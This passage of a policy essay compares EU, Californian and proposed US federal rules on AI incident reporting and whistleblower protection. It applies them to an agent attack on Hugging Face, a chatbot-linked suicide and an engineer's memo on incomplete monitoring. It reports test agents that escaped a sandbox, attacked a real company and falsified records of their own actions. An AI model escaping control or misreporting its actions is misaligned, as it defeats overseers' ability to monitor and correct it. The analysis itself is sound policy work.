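The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also add models trained with less computation, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers.

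The provider of such a model has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident can be the death of one person, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident counts even if the AI caused it only indirectly.

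The Act leaves the practical details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. They have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

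Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. The directive covers current and former employees and contractors, and protects their relatives from retaliation at work. It still requires a report to be about a breach, but breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule and violations that are very likely to happen. Because the Act contains a broad duty to reduce systemic risk, many serious dangers would arguably be breaches. The EU therefore comes close to protecting reports of danger without a separate test for them. But each member state applies the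 directive through its own employment law, so it protects employees in Dublin or Paris but probably not in San Francisco.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report violations of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover contractors and give people six years to file a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no financial reward. Sayidali and colleagues prefer it to SB 53 because it doesn't require a danger to threaten more than 50 people, and because it would prevent companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep disputes out of court.

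Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November.

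The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, is closer to the state laws. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives no state official a comparable power.

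The dispute over the bill is partly about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Suppose Congress required companies to report only incidents that injure somebody, and California required them to report every escape from a test environment. California's wider duty would disappear if the federal rule set a maximum, but companies would have to obey both laws if it set a minimum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill to displace only less stringent state laws and to expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him.

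A federal ceiling would save companies from following fifty sets of rules, and some dangers need a national response. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, still thinks Washington is the better place to regulate AI. The objection is that Congress might remove the states' rules and put little in their place. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation, but it can't repeal state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener complained that the federal government was doing nothing about AI while telling the states to do nothing either. He proposed SB 53 as the national standard.

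None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass.

### Three cases, law by law

The table shows whether these laws and Grassley's bill would require the company to report the attack on Hugging Face or a suicide linked to a chatbot. It also shows whether they would protect the engineer who wrote the memo about incomplete monitoring.

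| | Hugging Face attack | Suicide linked to a chatbot | Engineer's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Outside, according to the state; arguable | Outside | Protected if it reveals a breach of the company's framework; otherwise doubtful |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition, but not yet in force | Outside | Possibly protected, under general labor law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition | Outside | Possibly protected, under general whistleblower law |
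| EU, AI Act | Probably inside for a model on sale | Inside if the model led to the death | Protected as a report of a breach, if she works in the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | No duty to report | No duty to report | Probably protected |

Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, so only the incident category about deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was designed to provoke hacking in a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. They doubted that the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

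The evidence of deception grew stronger at the end of August, when outside investigators reported that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. On catastrophic risk, California's list of dangerous conduct includes an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and the agents did both. A company could still answer that nothing at Hugging Face came near 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and that the attack didn't make such a loss more likely. A court could reasonably decide either way and wouldn't be bound by the official's view.

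How EU law treats the attack depends on which model did what. The AI Act doesn't cover models still being researched before release, which probably excludes the model responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and it was already on sale. The Code of Practice includes cyberattacks among the breaches that companies should report within five days, but the Commission's power to fine began only in August, after the attack.

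A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot falls outside all three state laws. One death is far below 51, and a chatbot that answers its user is not out of control in the usual sense, though SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. Even hundreds of such deaths over a year would probably not count, because they would be separate incidents. In the EU a single death can be a serious incident, but the company could dispute whether its model led to the death, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. California covers the risk of suicide in a separate law on companion chatbots.

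The engineer's memo does not describe an incident, since nothing has happened yet. For SB 53 to protect her for reporting a danger, she would first have to show that her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. She would then need reasonable cause to believe that an agent on a few test machines could kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. She might have it if the model is very good at hacking and the machines can reach a power company, but probably not otherwise.

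Her better argument is that the company broke its own rules. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. If the company promised in that description to record every action, recording one in twenty is a violation, and section 1102.5 protects her for reporting it, whatever her job is. A vaguer promise would leave her with no clear violation to report, so SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less.

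Under Grassley's bill, she would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, which her memo probably supports. She would not need the framework or the 51 casualties.

### What a threshold gains and loses

A clear threshold lets a company know beforehand whether a duty applies, and lets a prosecutor prove that the company ignored that duty. A law against "dangerous AI" would give companies little guidance and leave judges too much discretion. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, and thresholds based on computation and revenue do this fairly well.

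The threshold for harm is harder to defend. Three of California's four incident categories apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has caused harm, and by then officials will probably have heard about it. The deception category can apply earlier, but Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to know whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk before it must report, even though reports are partly meant to help work that out. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power learn a good deal from near misses, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to report most near misses involving AI.

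Officials could also receive too many reports. Every AI company has minor security problems, and the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable. A sensible compromise is to set a lower threshold for requirements that take less work. A half-page notice takes little work, so the law could require one whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission, even if it does no damage. The law could require full investigations and outside audits, which take much more work, only after a more serious event. Arnold and Llerena make a similar proposal, with rules that officials can revise as they learn which incidents matter.

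California may move in this direction. In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked how the state could require outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks and a means of shutting models down. OpenAI has also called for a stronger SB 53, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wiener believes that his bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill did include the audits and shutdown mechanism that Newsom is now considering.

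The list of dangerous conduct leaves out other large harms. LawAI points out that if a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the attack is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people it kills. The same attack would count if an agent launched it by itself. Legislators therefore defined the category by how the harm happens as well as by its size. Apart from help with weapons, it covers only harm that a model does without meaningful human oversight or by evading control, which is roughly what people mean when they call AI a separate kind of hazard. The distinction matters little to the victims of an attack. It makes more sense for prevention, because the police can arrest a hacker, but only the developer can correct a model that attacks without instructions.

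### Back to the compliance department

Once a law covers a danger, a company's lawyers have to manage it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, turns SB 53 into a checklist. It advises them to put the filing dates in the calendar, identify the covered employees, review the company's insurance against employment claims, and settle the meaning of undefined words such as "discover", because a company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The advice is competent, but if a lawyer decides that a company "discovers" an incident only when it finishes investigating, the company can delay its report by weeks without hiding anything.

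Compliance staff now at least have a rule to compare the danger with, which they lacked when the engineer wrote her memo. Directors receive the anonymous reports every quarter, so they would find it harder to claim later that nobody told them. Shareholder suits succeed more often when directors ignored lawbreaking than when they ignored a lawful risk, so a breach of the framework would strengthen a suit against the board.

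Disputes about compliance can easily become disputes about wording. In February 2026, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* reported an accusation that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of the law, SB 53, said that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed them. No regulator has publicly confirmed the accusation. If OpenAI's reading is reasonable, it would face no penalty under the law, even if the safeguard in dispute would have been worth having.

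California has not announced any penalty under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and the state has sued OpenAI over it. The lawsuit may lead a court to consider whether the company followed its published safety rules. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must report each year on the incidents and employee warnings they have reviewed. They must combine the figures and remove the names, so readers may learn how many warnings there were but not which companies they concerned.
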